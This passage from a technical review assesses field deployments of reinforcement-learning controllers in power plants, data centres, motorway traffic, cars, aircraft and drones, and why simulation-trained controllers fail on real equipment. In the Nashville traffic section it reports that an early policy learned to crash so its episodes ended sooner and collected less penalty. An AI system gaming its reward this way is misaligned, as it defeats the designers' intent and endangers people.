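2. They trained a neural network to predict what the furnace would do next. Its structure follows the physical process, from grinding the coal to burning it to making steam.
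3. They used this simulator to try actions that were not in the records. They discarded any prediction that changed too much when they added small random errors to its inputs.
4. They reduced the reward for simulated situations unlike those in the records, and trained the policy on a mixture of real and simulated data.

The fourth step divides the reward by 1 + κ(l − p), where p measures how familiar a situation is, l is a threshold, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. With κ = 5, the value used in the team's benchmark tests, a situation 0.2 below the threshold receives half its normal reward. The policy can still improve on past operators, but the penalty reduces the reward for exploiting simulator errors.

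The simulator's published accuracy figures contain a mistake. Zhan and colleagues report a root-mean-square error of 0.00065 and a mean absolute error of 0.00155, but root-mean-square error can never be smaller than mean absolute error. They probably forgot to take the square root. If so, the true root-mean-square error is about 0.026, some 40 times the published figure. The simulator is still more accurate than the alternatives they tested.

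The reward gave 80% of its weight to combustion efficiency and 20% to reducing nitrogen oxides. A Lagrangian constraint covered limits such as furnace pressure, temperature and the power the plant had to deliver. The team summed all violations, using weights chosen by experts, and capped only the total, so fewer temperature violations could offset more pressure violations.

Zhan and colleagues report results for six tests at two of the plants, at outputs between 200 and 310 MW. Most lasted 1 to 1.5 hours, and one lasted just over two. The largest gain in combustion efficiency in each test ranged from 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points. In the best test, efficiency rose from 93.34% to 93.99%, enough to produce the same heat with about 0.7% less coal. The team estimates that a gain of half a point would save a 600 MW unit over 4,000 tonnes of coal a year, but tests this short cannot show that a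 gain would last all year.

The comparison is also weak. Each test compares the best efficiency reached with the efficiency at the start, without a similar hour under normal operation. If efficiency had not improved and 60 independent readings had varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, the highest would still exceed the first by about 0.35 points on average. The gains are probably not all noise, because the exhaust gas also cooled by nearly 9°C in the best test, a sign that less heat was escaping. But engineers often calculate a boiler's efficiency partly from its exhaust temperature, so the two results may not be independent. Operators may also have adjusted the furnace more carefully during a test.

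Zhan and colleagues write that the system ensured safe operation, but they give no count of violations at any plant. They tested the constraint numerically only on a simulated running robot with a limit on its total torque. At the plants, the policy's recommendations went to operators, who controlled the valves, and the paper does not report how often they rejected the advice. Most of the team worked for JD Technology, which developed the system, and they reported their own measurements. They say industry experts checked the projects before accepting them.

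### Cooling buildings and data centres

Google automated the control of cooling in its data centres in stages. In 2016 its AI subsidiary DeepMind described a system that recommended settings for cooling equipment, which staff then reviewed and applied. By 2018 the system was applying them itself. According to Su and colleagues, every five minutes it reads thousands of sensors, uses neural networks to predict the effects of different actions, and picks the action expected to use the least energy within safety limits.

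DeepMind and Google described several layers of protection. The software discarded actions whose effects it could not predict confidently, then checked the rest against limits set by the data centre's staff. The local control system checked each command again before carrying it out. Staff could also switch back to conventional control at any time. The companies themselves reported average savings of about 30%.

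Researchers could disagree about whether this system is RL. It predicts the results of possible actions and chooses the best, which is close to model predictive control with a learned model. Su and colleagues call it RL, but others might reserve the term for systems that learn a policy from reward. The limits and checks would work the same way with a different optimiser.

DeepMind and Google later tested RL with the equipment company Trane at two commercial sites. Jerry Luo and colleagues reported energy savings of about 9% and 13% in their 2022 paper on the trials. The trials are better evidence than a simulation because the controllers operated the real cooling systems of working buildings. Su and colleagues describe constraint-aware measures for keeping the buildings safe, but they do not give the length of the trials or the number of violations.

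The Canadian telecommunications company TELUS and the Vector Institute ran pilots at small data centres. According to Su and colleagues, the pilots cut annual electricity use by nearly 12%. About 40% of the energy at TELUS's sites goes to cooling, so if the 12% refers to a site's total consumption, cooling energy fell by about 30%.

The review's largest figure comes from a 15,000-square-metre commercial building in northern Europe. Engineers built a digital twin (a simulator calibrated to the building's energy data) and trained controllers on it. The controllers reportedly cut spending on heating, ventilation and air conditioning by 54% without any loss of comfort or air quality. Such a large cut is surprising because the building already had modern controls and used only 32 kilowatt-hours per square metre a year. Spending also depends on energy prices and on when a building uses power, and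 the review does not report spending before the change, so the figure is best treated as the developer's claim.

In 2025, Xianyuan Zhan, who led the DeepThermal work, and colleagues reported a longer trial of another controller trained offline, which ran air-cooling units in a large working data centre. In about 2,000 hours of experiments, they reported savings of 14% to 21% in cooling energy and no violations of safety or operating limits. These results come from the developers themselves and amount to less than three months of operation, but they are much stronger evidence than the coal-plant tests because the trial was far longer and no operator screened or carried out each action.

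A few learned controllers have operated equipment directly. In 2018 Nevena Lazic and colleagues at Google described one that set fan speeds and water valves on a server floor. It learned a simple model from a few hours of exploration within a cautious range and used model predictive control to choose its actions. It used energy more efficiently than the existing feedback controllers. A server floor suits this kind of learning because it warms up over minutes, which gives a backup controller time to react.

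### A water heater and four gas turbines

*Reinforcement-Learning-Based Smart Water Heater Control* (2023) tested several RL methods on an electric water heater, with no training beforehand. Electricity cost more at some times of day, and the controllers sent the heater standard commands to use less power or heat more water in advance. They cut its electricity costs by 11% to 14% compared with normal operation. The controllers could learn on the real device because a mistake would probably lead only to a higher bill or a cool shower. Learning this way would not be acceptable where an error could damage a transformer or a furnace.

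Dubai's electricity and water authority, DEWA, and Siemens Energy developed an RL tuner for gas turbines in 2019. It uses a digital twin to optimise the temperature of the gas entering the turbine and to lower emissions. Su and colleagues report that it runs on four turbines and reduces the need for seasonal tuning. They also give a forecast that turbine upgrades will make about 25% fewer outages possible, but this figure is not for the tuner alone. These are company claims, and their review gives no baseline or record of violations to check them against.

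### A live feeder in California

None of these systems controlled voltage on a live distribution feeder. MacDonald, Baudette and colleagues did so in Riverside, California, using extremum seeking, which is not RL (*Field Demonstration of Inverter-based Voltage Management using Extremum Seeking Control*). This method varies a control slightly and measures whether the result improves. It has no trained policy and does not require values for the feeder's resistance and reactance.

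Suppose u is the commanded solar output and J(u) is the squared difference between the voltage and its target. The controller adds a small wave to its command, a·sin(ωt), so the measured error becomes approximately

J(u) + a·J′(u)·sin(ωt).

The slope J′(u) shows whether more output would raise or lower the error. To find it, the controller multiplies the measurement by the same wave and averages over time, which leaves a·J′(u)/2. It then moves u in the direction that reduces the error. Several inverters can do this at once if their waves have different frequencies.

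The team ran 13 tests, totaling about 64 hours, on solar panels at three university buildings between January and July 2020. Two of the buildings were on one of Riverside Public Utilities' feeders and the third was on another. The inverters accepted a new limit on their output only every 30 seconds, so each wave had to last at least ten minutes, compared with less than a minute in earlier laboratory tests. The inverters also offered too little control of reactive power to be useful, so the controllers could influence the voltage only by reducing solar output.

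MacDonald and colleagues report that most tests went as expected and two failed, one because of a software bug. In the other, on a Saturday in July, the voltage barely responded to the wave, perhaps because demand was low. The controller got the sign of the slope wrong and held back solar output for the whole test, even though the voltage was below its target. This only wasted solar energy, but a sign error in the other direction would have raised a voltage that was already too high.

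The successful tests were also easier than they sound, because the team set the voltage target above the measured voltage. The correct action was usually to raise the panels to full output, which panels without a controller would have done anyway. In one test an operator lowered the target partway through, and the controller began to reduce output shortly before the test ended. The team compared the controller's behaviour with what an engineer would expect, not with another control method, so the tests do not show that it kept voltages closer to the target than standard inverter settings would have.

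The trial still exposed problems that a learned controller would face on the same feeders, including slow inverters, coarse commands and voltages that depend heavily on other customers. A policy trained in simulation would not need ten minutes to find the right direction. But it would rely on what it had learned about the feeder, whereas extremum seeking starts again from new measurements.

### Is use confined to low-risk, small-scale systems?

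Su and colleagues conclude from their deployment cases that safe RL "has been piloted and applied in low-risk, small-scale systems". They also count ordinary RL as safe RL, reasoning that any method used in practice must already avoid violations. They thereby assume that these methods are safe, which a field trial should test. DeepThermal is the only case they explicitly identify as using a safe RL technique.

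"Small-scale" does not describe all the systems well, as the following comparison shows. The last column is partly inferred from how each system works.

| System | Scale | Who or what carries out the action | What limits the harm from a bad action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiangsu voltage control | A city's transmission grid | Almost certainly nobody | The settings stay in the software |
| DeepThermal | Plants producing hundreds of megawatts | Plant operators | Operators can ignore the advice |
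| Google's cooling system | Several data centres | Local control system | Repeated checks, and staff can take over |
| Data-centre trial of 2025 | One large data centre | Cooling units | Temperatures change slowly |
| Water heater | One household appliance | The heater | The main cost is money or comfort |

DeepThermal carries little risk, even though power stations are large and can cause harm, because it only gives advice. The cooling systems carry little risk because they act slowly and can fall back on conventional control. "Low-risk" is therefore a more accurate description than "small-scale", as long as it refers to the controller's authority as well as the equipment. The same software on the same plant would be riskier without the operator or the backup.

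Su and colleagues consider RL unsuitable for relay protection, which must respond to any fault within milliseconds, and for the most critical dispatch decisions, where model-based optimisation gives firmer assurance. They also advise against it where an accurate model already exists or where data are scarce, as in extreme weather. This advice is hard to reconcile with the first use they list as suitable, replacing optimal power flow for the control of generators and loads. They also list voltage control and the coordination of many inverters as suitable, but none of their deployment cases involves either.

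## Learned controllers on roads and in the open air

Learned controllers on public roads have also had limited authority. In the best-documented trial, a policy adjusted the cruise control of up to 100 cars, while drivers steered and the cars' own software maintained the distance to the vehicle ahead.

### Smoothing traffic on a Nashville motorway

In dense traffic, a driver who brakes slightly makes the next driver brake a little harder, and a few dozen cars back someone has to stop. This stop-and-go wave travels backwards, and each driver it reaches burns extra fuel by braking and speeding up again. A car that leaves a larger gap can slow down gently, so the drivers behind it don't have to brake as hard.

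CIRCLES, a group of universities working with carmakers, tried this on Interstate 24 near Nashville from 14 to 18 November 2022. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes two layers of control. A central server used the test cars' reports and live traffic data, which arrived about three minutes late, to calculate target speeds along the road. Software in each car then determined how to follow the target. Some cars ran an RL policy and others a conventional controller.

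Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) describe the RL policy in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*. It chooses the maximum speed and the following gap (roughly 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds) for the car's adaptive cruise control. Its inputs include the car's speed and recent acceleration, the server's targets, and whether there is a vehicle within about 80 metres. The team left out the exact distance to that vehicle so that the policy could run on more types of car.

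The team trained the policy with PPO in a one-lane simulator. A lead car replayed a recorded drive on Interstate 24, and the learning car followed it. Behind came 24 simulated human drivers, who used the Intelligent Driver Model with settings that make waves grow. The reward at each step was

1 − c₁a² − c₂(v − v*)² − c₃E − c₄P,

where a is the car's acceleration, v its speed, v* the target speed, and E the average fuel use of the car and its followers. P is 1 if the gap is too small or too large and 0 otherwise, and the c's are weights.

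The team needed five versions to reach the final controller. The first rewarded only low fuel use and gentle acceleration, and the policy learned to crash. Every step earned a negative reward, so crashing presumably limited the total penalty by ending the episode early. The second version added a constant reward per step and a penalty for bad gaps, but the crashes continued. The third also counted the followers' fuel use and considered a longer period, and the crashes stopped. That policy always kept the largest gap allowed, so the fourth version penalized the gap itself. The fifth adjusted the cruise-control settings instead of controlling acceleration directly.

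### What kept the cars apart

This reward does not guarantee a safe distance on a real road. The test relied on the cars' factory cruise control to maintain one. The cruise control used its own radar, and the policy could only choose among settings that any driver could select.

The team also limited the speed setting to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the previous second, and then to between 20 and 73 mph. These limits mostly make the ride smoother. A car stopped in a jam would have a setting of at least 20 mph, and only the cruise control would keep it from hitting the vehicle ahead.

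The earlier versions, which set the acceleration directly, had a separate failsafe in the simulator. With both cars travelling at 30 metres per second, the failsafe braked the following car at 3 m/s² once the gap fell to 30 metres. If the car ahead then braked at 8 m/s², it would stop in about 56 metres. The follower would need 150 metres to stop but would have only 86, the gap plus the lead car's stopping distance. Jang and colleagues call this failsafe a soft constraint and note that the real cars had many others.

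Their log of the week shows what else can go wrong:

| Day | Cars running the RL policy | Faults recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 5 | Slow response from the cruise control, missing speed targets, unreliable check of travel direction, speed setting of 59 mph at a full stop |
| Tuesday | 8 (bad weather) | None |
| Wednesday | Over 80, plus 10 with a test version | Some eastbound locations identified as westbound, server offline for about 10 minutes |
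| Thursday | Over 80, plus 10 with a test version | Server slow or unresponsive |
| Friday | 100 | None |

Almost all of these faults were in the software around the policy. The 59 mph setting would have been dangerous if the policy had controlled the throttle directly.

The number of RL cars is slightly uncertain. Jang and colleagues count 100 Nissans on Friday, but Lee and colleagues include Cadillacs and Toyotas in the fleet of 100. More importantly for safety, Jang and colleagues do not report how often drivers took over or how close the cars came to colliding.

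### Whether the traffic became smoother

The 276 cameras along 4.2 miles of the motorway recorded about 600,000 vehicle tracks each morning. The team estimated each vehicle's fuel use from its type, speed and acceleration and from the slope of the road.

Traffic differs too much from day to day for a simple comparison of days with and without the test cars, so Jang and colleagues compared vehicles at different distances behind the nearest active test car. Those close behind one drove more slowly on average, varied their speed less and used less fuel per second. On Friday, in slower traffic, speeds and accelerations also varied less within 300 metres of a test car than between 300 and 600 metres. The team's measure of this spread was 10.2 for the nearer group and 14.4 for the farther one. This measure is proportional to the square of the area that the data cover on a plot of speed against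 acceleration, so the area was about 16% smaller for the nearer group.

The fuel result is weaker than it looks, because slower cars usually burn less fuel per second even if the traffic is no smoother. For example, a car travelling at 12 metres per second might burn 1.2 grams of fuel per second, and one travelling at 9 metres per second might burn 1.0. The slower car burns less per second but 11% more per metre, which is the measure that matters to a driver with a fixed distance to cover.

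The test cars were also not spread randomly along the road and over the morning. Vehicles near a test car were more likely to be in places and at times with many test cars, where traffic may have differed for other reasons. Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary and write only that the findings suggest a smoothing effect.

In a simulation using one recording of congested traffic, miles per gallon rose by 9% when 4% of the cars used the policy. The real test cars supplied only about 1% of the recorded data points, though that figure includes traffic in both directions and during quieter hours. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses nine weeks of recordings from the same road in 2024, so it can estimate how much smoothing might save but not how much the 2022 test saved.

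Smoothing traffic waves does not require a learned controller. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) describes a hand-designed controller on an open motorway. Over the 1.4 km behind the controlled car, the variance of speed was half that in front, although waves began to reappear after about 600 metres. This comparison is cleaner than the one for the RL fleet because traffic just ahead of and just behind the same car shares the same road, time and weather.

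Jang and colleagues also compared the two approaches in simulation, using two versions of the server's speed planner. When a wave passed through, the deployed RL policy reached 46 miles per gallon with one planner and 49 with the other, while the best hand-designed controller reached 45 and 43. At a bottleneck, the hand-designed controller did slightly better, with 35.0 and 35.3 miles per gallon against 34.6 for the RL policy.

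### Speed limits on the same motorway

Another RL system on Interstate 24 has come closer to routine operation. In 2024 Yuhang Zhang and colleagues reported training policies in a traffic simulator to set variable speed limits, and then using them to run 67 sign controllers along 17 miles of the road. Separate rules blocked invalid limits and enforced the requirements of the state's transport department.

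By April 2024, soon after its launch, the system had made about 10 million decisions. The safety rules left up to 98% of the policies' choices unchanged, so they corrected at least 2%, or about 200,000 decisions if that share applies to the whole period. A rule may only enforce a convention about how limits change along the road, so a correction does not mean that a crash was near. But the corrections were needed because the policies had not learned to satisfy all the rules by themselves.

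*Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) uses the motorway's cameras to assess how well the signs warn drivers in advance. The policies only set the posted limits, and drivers still choose their own speed and watch the road. A good crash record would therefore reflect the drivers' behaviour as well as the policies.

### Cars that make their own driving decisions

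Trials in which RL makes a car's driving decisions are rarer. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) finds that the overwhelming majority of studies use only simulation.

An early exception came from the British company Wayve, where in 2018 Alex Kendall and colleagues let a car learn to follow a lane on a 250-metre stretch of road using a single camera. The reward was the distance the car covered before the safety driver took over, and the car learned the task in a handful of attempts. Because the safety driver provides both the protection and the training signal, the policy learns about a mistake only when a person has to correct it. That is workable at low speed, but at motorway speed a person may react too late.

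*From Learning to Mastery* (2025) also trains on a real vehicle with a person who can take over. For the first 10,000 steps, the car behaved almost randomly and the person often had to intervene. By 80,000 steps, it could complete its training route unaided. At ten decisions a second, that would be a little over two hours of driving. The team then tested the car on a second route, where it passed a stationary vehicle. These results show that learning on a real car can be fast. Completing a route once is weak evidence of reliability, however, since a policy that fails one attempt in ten would usually succeed on a single attempt.

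Zhong Cao and colleagues (2023) used a conventional planner as the fallback for a car's RL policy, which improves as the car collects data. The software estimates the confidence that the policy would do better than the planner in the current situation, and uses the policy only when that confidence is high enough. They tested the method in simulation and on an experimental vehicle, which they also demonstrated at the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing. They report that the method matched or outperformed the planner at every stage of training. The car may still be unsafe wherever the planner is, because the method is designed only to do at least as well as the planner. It also depends on the confidence estimates, which are hardest to get right for rare situations.

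A more recent system gives RL a larger role. *DriveZero* (2026) describes a planner, DriveRL, that learned by self-play without copying human drivers. Recorded drives supplied only the starting scenes and goals. The developers varied the simulation widely and included recorded errors from the car's perception software so that the planner would learn to handle them. They then installed it on a small fleet, and it controlled a car on a crowded city road.

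The road test goes further than the self-play studies in simulation, because the other drivers were real people who did not share the car's policy. But the developers do not report the distance driven or the number of takeovers or near misses, and they offer a video as the demonstration. Their evidence therefore shows that the planner can drive in dense traffic, but not how often it makes mistakes there.

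### RL inside current driving systems

Developers now use RL for particular parts of a driving system. In the road version of *DriveZero*, RL trains the planner, while separate modules detect objects, build the map and supply the route. Alpamayo-R1, which Nvidia described in 2025, first learns from recorded driving. RL then improves its written reasoning and makes the path it chooses more consistent with that reasoning. Nvidia reports that the model has driven on city streets and takes about a tenth of a second per decision.

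Waymo, which operates robotaxis in several American cities, wrote in December 2025 that it trains its driving software partly with RL in simulation, as its researchers did in the 2022 study of San Francisco driving. The company has not published figures on how much of its cars' behaviour comes from RL.

Waymo publishes its crash rates. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company compared 56.7 million miles driven without a person at the wheel, up to January 2025, with human driving on surface streets in the same cities. The robotaxis' rate of crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or worse was 85% lower. Such crashes are rare, so the exact percentage is uncertain. The comparison is also with the average driver, a group that includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars.

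Even a precise crash rate would describe the whole service, including the sensors, the perception software, the planner, the checks on its output, the choice of streets and the staff who help a stuck car. If a planner proposes a dangerous action once every 1,000 miles and other software catches 999 out of 1,000 of them, the fleet has one crash per million miles. A planner that errs once every 100,000 miles, with checks that catch nine errors out of ten, gives the same crash rate. Nobody could tell from the crash statistics that the first planner errs 100 times as often as the second.

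To isolate the effect of RL, a company would have to run two versions of its software, one trained with RL and one without but otherwise identical, on the same streets and with the same checks. It could also count how often each version's proposals need correction. Corrections are far more frequent than crashes, so measuring their rate takes fewer miles.

### Balloons over the Pacific

In 2020 Marc Bellemare and colleagues described an RL controller for Loon, a company that provided internet access from balloons in the stratosphere. The controller moved a balloon up or down to find winds that would keep it near its target. In a 39-day controlled comparison over the Pacific, it outperformed Loon's previous algorithm, and the company used it at several other locations around the world.

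The balloon experiment is stronger evidence that learning improved performance than any of the road trials, because it compared the learned controller with the existing one. It is less informative about safety, because a poor decision usually let a balloon drift out of range of the people it served, and the controller had many hours to correct it.

### A fighter aircraft with safety pilots aboard

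Errors develop much faster in the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test control software. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used it in the Air Combat Evolution programme. According to DefenseScoop (2024), machine-learning agents first controlled its flight path in December 2022, and in September 2023 the aircraft flew against a crewed F-16. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the agents taught themselves air combat in "billions" of simulations, which describes RL.

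The aircraft used run-time assurance, with a human pilot as the last backup. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that the team wrote safety algorithms for the AI pilot and added other failsafes. The safety pilots aboard could disengage the AI independently, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place.

The X-62A's published safety record is good. DARPA states in a video that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight, and the base reports that the pilots never needed the safety switch during the dogfights. In May 2024 the aircraft carried Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, through combat manoeuvres against a simulated threat. Neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls, according to the Air Force's 310th Space Wing. FlightGlobal reports that a safety pilot is always aboard when the jet flies.

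There were few flights, and sources differ on the number. DefenseScoop reports 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, while Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 21 before the dogfights began. The programme made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, sometimes within a day, so the early flights are only partial evidence about the software used in later ones. Some changes were presumably needed because the real aircraft differed from the simulator. DARPA (2023) quoted a participant in the first flights who reported no major issues but some differences from the simulations.

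The record also covers the agents and their protections together, so a flight would still count as free of violations if a safety algorithm stopped an agent from flying too low. The claim about the safety switch covers only the pilots' interventions during the dogfights. The programme manager declined to give the results of the first dogfights because they are classified, so outsiders cannot judge whether the agents flew cautiously or won while staying within the limits. Still, the flights show that a team can test learned control of a fast aircraft without an accident if it uses independent safeguards.

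### Drone swarms outdoors

There is little public evidence on outdoor drone swarms controlled by RL, and the documented flights involve only a handful of drones. The five drones in *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs* flew outdoors among pillars, around a display tower and through a short stretch of forest. The results for each environment come from a single flight, so the published averages and standard deviations describe variation during that flight and don't measure how much a second flight would have differed. A policy that collided in one flight out of five would have about a 50% chance of completing three outdoor flights without a collision.

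*Probabilistic Energy Modeling Unifies Versatile Swarm Control* (2026) covers more tasks. Without retraining, one policy flew small indoor drones and larger outdoor ones, including in woodland without satellite navigation. In simulations with 10 to 100 drones, it succeeded in 96% to 100% of attempts. The method uses probabilistic energy models, so these flights are evidence about decentralised swarm control in general and not necessarily about RL.

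The record for single drones is clearer but also short. *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025) reports 20 outdoor flights of an RL-controlled drone, 15 in a flight arena and five among trees with dense undergrowth. The drone reached 4 metres per second and never crashed. Together, the flights covered 589 metres and lasted about five minutes. They did not test whether the drone could avoid other drones, as it would have to in a swarm.

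Teams using conventional methods have tested outdoor swarms in some conditions that are harder to reproduce indoors. In *Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms* (2026), four drones flew through a gate while keeping a triangular formation and avoiding moving obstacles. Each drone planned its path by sampling many possible actions. The drones performed measurably worse than in simulation, which the team attributes to onboard computers that could process fewer samples. A trained policy, which needs little computing in flight, could have an advantage here.

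*Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (2025) describes a swarm that followed rules modelled on animal groups. The swarm flew near Bordeaux in April 2025, in gusts of up to 33 km/h. In one scenario, an additional drone acted as an intruder and repeatedly flew towards the centre of the swarm. A test like this would be especially useful for RL swarms trained only by self-play.

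## Why controllers that are safe in simulation can fail on real equipment

Real equipment exposes a controller to every flaw in its simulator at once, so a failed test rarely shows which flaw was responsible. To find out, researchers change one thing at a time, usually in a second simulator that stands in for the real system. In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) did this for traffic lights. They adjusted two traffic simulators until a policy trained in the first performed about equally well in both. They then altered the second simulator's sensors, delays, vehicles or goals in 33 different settings. Policies did worse under every kind of change, but the size of the loss did not predict how much of it a remedy could recover. The main measure was travel time, so the study does not show how often the policies would violate safety limits.

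### Wrong line data

Records of low-voltage grids are often inaccurate because documentation is incomplete and equipment ages. In *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids*, Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues (2026) counted the violations of grid limits that such errors cause. They simulated a future year of demand on the layout of a real grid in northern Germany. Their controller can measure and control only 10% of the connection points. A classifier first decides whether the grid exceeds its limits, and if it does, an RL policy chooses the cuts to solar output, car charging and heat pump use.

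The team trained one version on correct line data and another on data with random errors, with a standard deviation of 5%, added to each line's resistance, reactance and capacitance. They then ran both versions on the correct grid. The version trained on correct data reduced the total size of violations by 98.9% and left 60 cases in violation. The version trained on data with errors reduced it by 79.6% and left 301. Its classifier missed 119 violations, compared with 4 for the other version, and the policy never acts on a violation that the classifier misses.

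Shi and colleagues found little effect from impedance errors of up to 20%. The results probably differ because the controllers operate at different distances from the limit. The German policy gets a higher reward the less it cuts, so it often stops just inside the voltage limit. If it has to raise the voltage by 0.06 p.u. and its correction is 5% off, the error is 0.003 p.u. That is harmless in the middle of a wide band, but it causes a violation if the margin is only 0.002 p.u.

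The result comes from a single set of random errors, which happened to make voltages look higher than they were, so the controller usually cut too little. The version trained on wrong data also had a different network and a reward that gave violations less than half the weight (0.33 against 0.77). These differences may explain part of the gap.

Petrusev, Putratama and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reinforcement learning for robust voltage control in distribution grids under uncertainties* that conventional optimisation also needs accurate line data. Some modelling errors can affect RL less. In *Curriculum-based Reinforcement Learning for Distribution System Critical Load Restoration* (2022), learned controllers broke voltage limits less than model predictive controllers did, because the predictive controllers used a linear approximation while the learned ones had trained on the full power-flow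 equations. But the test used the same simulation software as the training, and the paper acknowledges that the learned controllers would still perform worse if the software differed from the real grid.

Some training simulators leave out the power lines. *LLM-Based Hierarchical Coordinated Control with Continuation-Aware Policy Learning* (2026) compares controllers for a virtual power plant, which is a group of small generators, batteries and loads that one operator runs as a unit. The controller that was cheapest in a fast model that treats the grid as a single point cost about 9% more to run in a detailed grid model.

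### Training on many simulators

The usual remedy for uncertain parameters is domain randomisation, which randomly varies them in the simulator at the start of each training episode. For acrobatic drones, *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varies air drag by up to 50% and the response to commands by up to 20%, with delays between 4 and 36 milliseconds. In *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026), success at steep angles dropped significantly when training left out random disturbance forces or random changes in the drone's response.

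Domain randomisation trains a policy π to maximise its expected return J(π, ξ), averaged over many values of the simulator's parameters ξ. This average can hide a dangerous case. If the policy fails on only one simulated feeder in a hundred, but the real feeder resembles that one, the real feeder will violate its safety limits all day.

Robust training instead looks for the policy with the best worst case:

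maximise over π the minimum of J(π, ξ) over all ξ in Ξ,

where Ξ is a set of parameters that the designer chooses. The limits can get the same treatment, with C(π, ξ) ≤ d for every ξ in the set. This removes the problem with averages, but the policy has to be cautious enough for the least favourable feeder even if the real one is much easier to control. In practice, training can also only search for the worst case and may miss it. Su and colleagues describe robust RL as underexplored in power systems.

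With either method, someone has to choose the range. *Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this choice brittle, because a policy trained on too narrow a range may not generalise. It tests a method that keeps widening the range as long as the policy succeeds often enough. Too wide a range makes training unstable and policies overly cautious, according to *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The paper favours adding a learned correction to a conventional controller, so the policy has less to learn. It also notes that earlier work of this kind had not shown whether the correction preserves the conventional controller's stability.

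The theory in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) assumes that the range of simulated parameters very probably includes those of the real system. A controller trained over that range can therefore still violate safety limits if the real values lie outside it. It can also violate them if the simulator omits an effect entirely, such as a stuck breaker, which varying the line resistance cannot reproduce.

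### Delay

Most simulators assume that actions take effect instantly, according to *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025). On a real machine, a correction can arrive after the error it was meant to fix has changed. Suppose a drone hovers 10 cm to one side of its target, and at each step the controller moves it back by 1.2 times the measured error. With fresh measurements, the error goes from 10 to −2 to 0.4 cm. With measurements one step old, it goes from 10 to −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2 and 19.1 cm, and the swings keep growing. Without delay, the controller is stable as long as it corrects by less than 2 times the measured error. One step of delay lowers that limit to 1 times the error, and two steps lower it to about 0.62 times.

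*E2E-Fly* (2026) traces the delay in its drones mainly to the motors and communication. It warns that leaving the communication delay out of the simulator often leads to rapid oscillation or even a complete loss of control. In its simulations, the *Quad-LCD* (2025) team counted straying more than 1.5 metres from the path as a crash. An RL policy crashed in 47% of runs without motor noise and in every run with it. On the policy's best path, the largest error grew from 38 cm to over 1.5 metres once the simulator included motor delay and noise. The team built this policy as a comparison for its own method, which crashed in 6% of runs, so RL specialists might have tuned the policy better.

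Delay was also the most damaging change in Al Rafi and colleagues' traffic-light tests, where policies made a decision every 10 seconds but their commands took effect 20 to 60 seconds later. Two methods that predict the traffic at the moment a command will take effect recovered most of the lost performance, even though both always assumed a 20-second delay. Training with the delay but acting on the current traffic helped much less, so a policy that experiences delay in training may still not compensate for it.

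Prediction works less well when the delay varies unpredictably or the surroundings change during the delay. A safety filter needs the same correction for delay, as in the earlier example of a drone braking before a wall. Its designer has to allow for the longest plausible delay rather than the average.

### Faulty sensors and weak motors

Realistic sensor noise had little effect in the German grid study, where the controller still reduced the size of violations by 98.8%. But that noise averaged zero. Averaging 25 independent voltmeter readings reduces a typical random error of 0.005 p.u. to about 0.001 p.u., but it doesn't help if the meter always reads 0.005 p.u. too low. A safety filter that uses the same meter is subject to the same error. A second, independent sensor can reveal it.

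Real sensors also fail in ways that depend on the situation. *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested drones that right themselves and take off again after a fall. The drones differed most from simulation in how far they drifted, which the team attributes mainly to a sensor that estimates motion from images of the ground. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) found a larger gap on a low-cost physical test platform. An agent scored about 11.6 in the simulation it was trained in, on a scale where random actions score 0 and a person normally scores 1. It scored below 0.03 on the platform, and also when only its inputs came from the real world.

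One remedy is to estimate the true reading before passing it to the policy. In the traffic-light tests, this worked better on average than training the policy to ignore sensor errors. But when vehicle detectors failed completely, even the best remedy often left traffic slower than no remedy.

A policy that works in simulation can also wear out real motors. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that jerky commands may be optimal in an idealised simulator but strain real rotors and make the drone harder to control. The team penalised such commands in training and added random errors of about 5% to the simulated movement.

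A filter also depends on the motors producing the thrust its model assumes. If a drone's thrust is normally twice its weight and worn motors or a weak battery reduce that thrust by 10%, its largest sideways acceleration falls from 1.73g to 1.50g, and its stopping distance grows by about 16%. Unless the filter's model includes this loss, the filter will allow speeds at which the drone can no longer stop in time.

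### Rare and unfamiliar situations

Distribution shift can occur even when the equipment matches the simulator exactly, because the world around it has changed. In one measured case, the self-play driving policy caused about ten times as many collisions in unfamiliar traffic. Rare events are harder to measure. An event that happens once in a million miles had only about a 10% chance of appearing in the 100,000 miles of San Francisco recordings that Waymo's researchers used. Training on the hardest recorded segments makes better use of the data. A simulator can also create rare events on purpose, but only those somebody has thought of.

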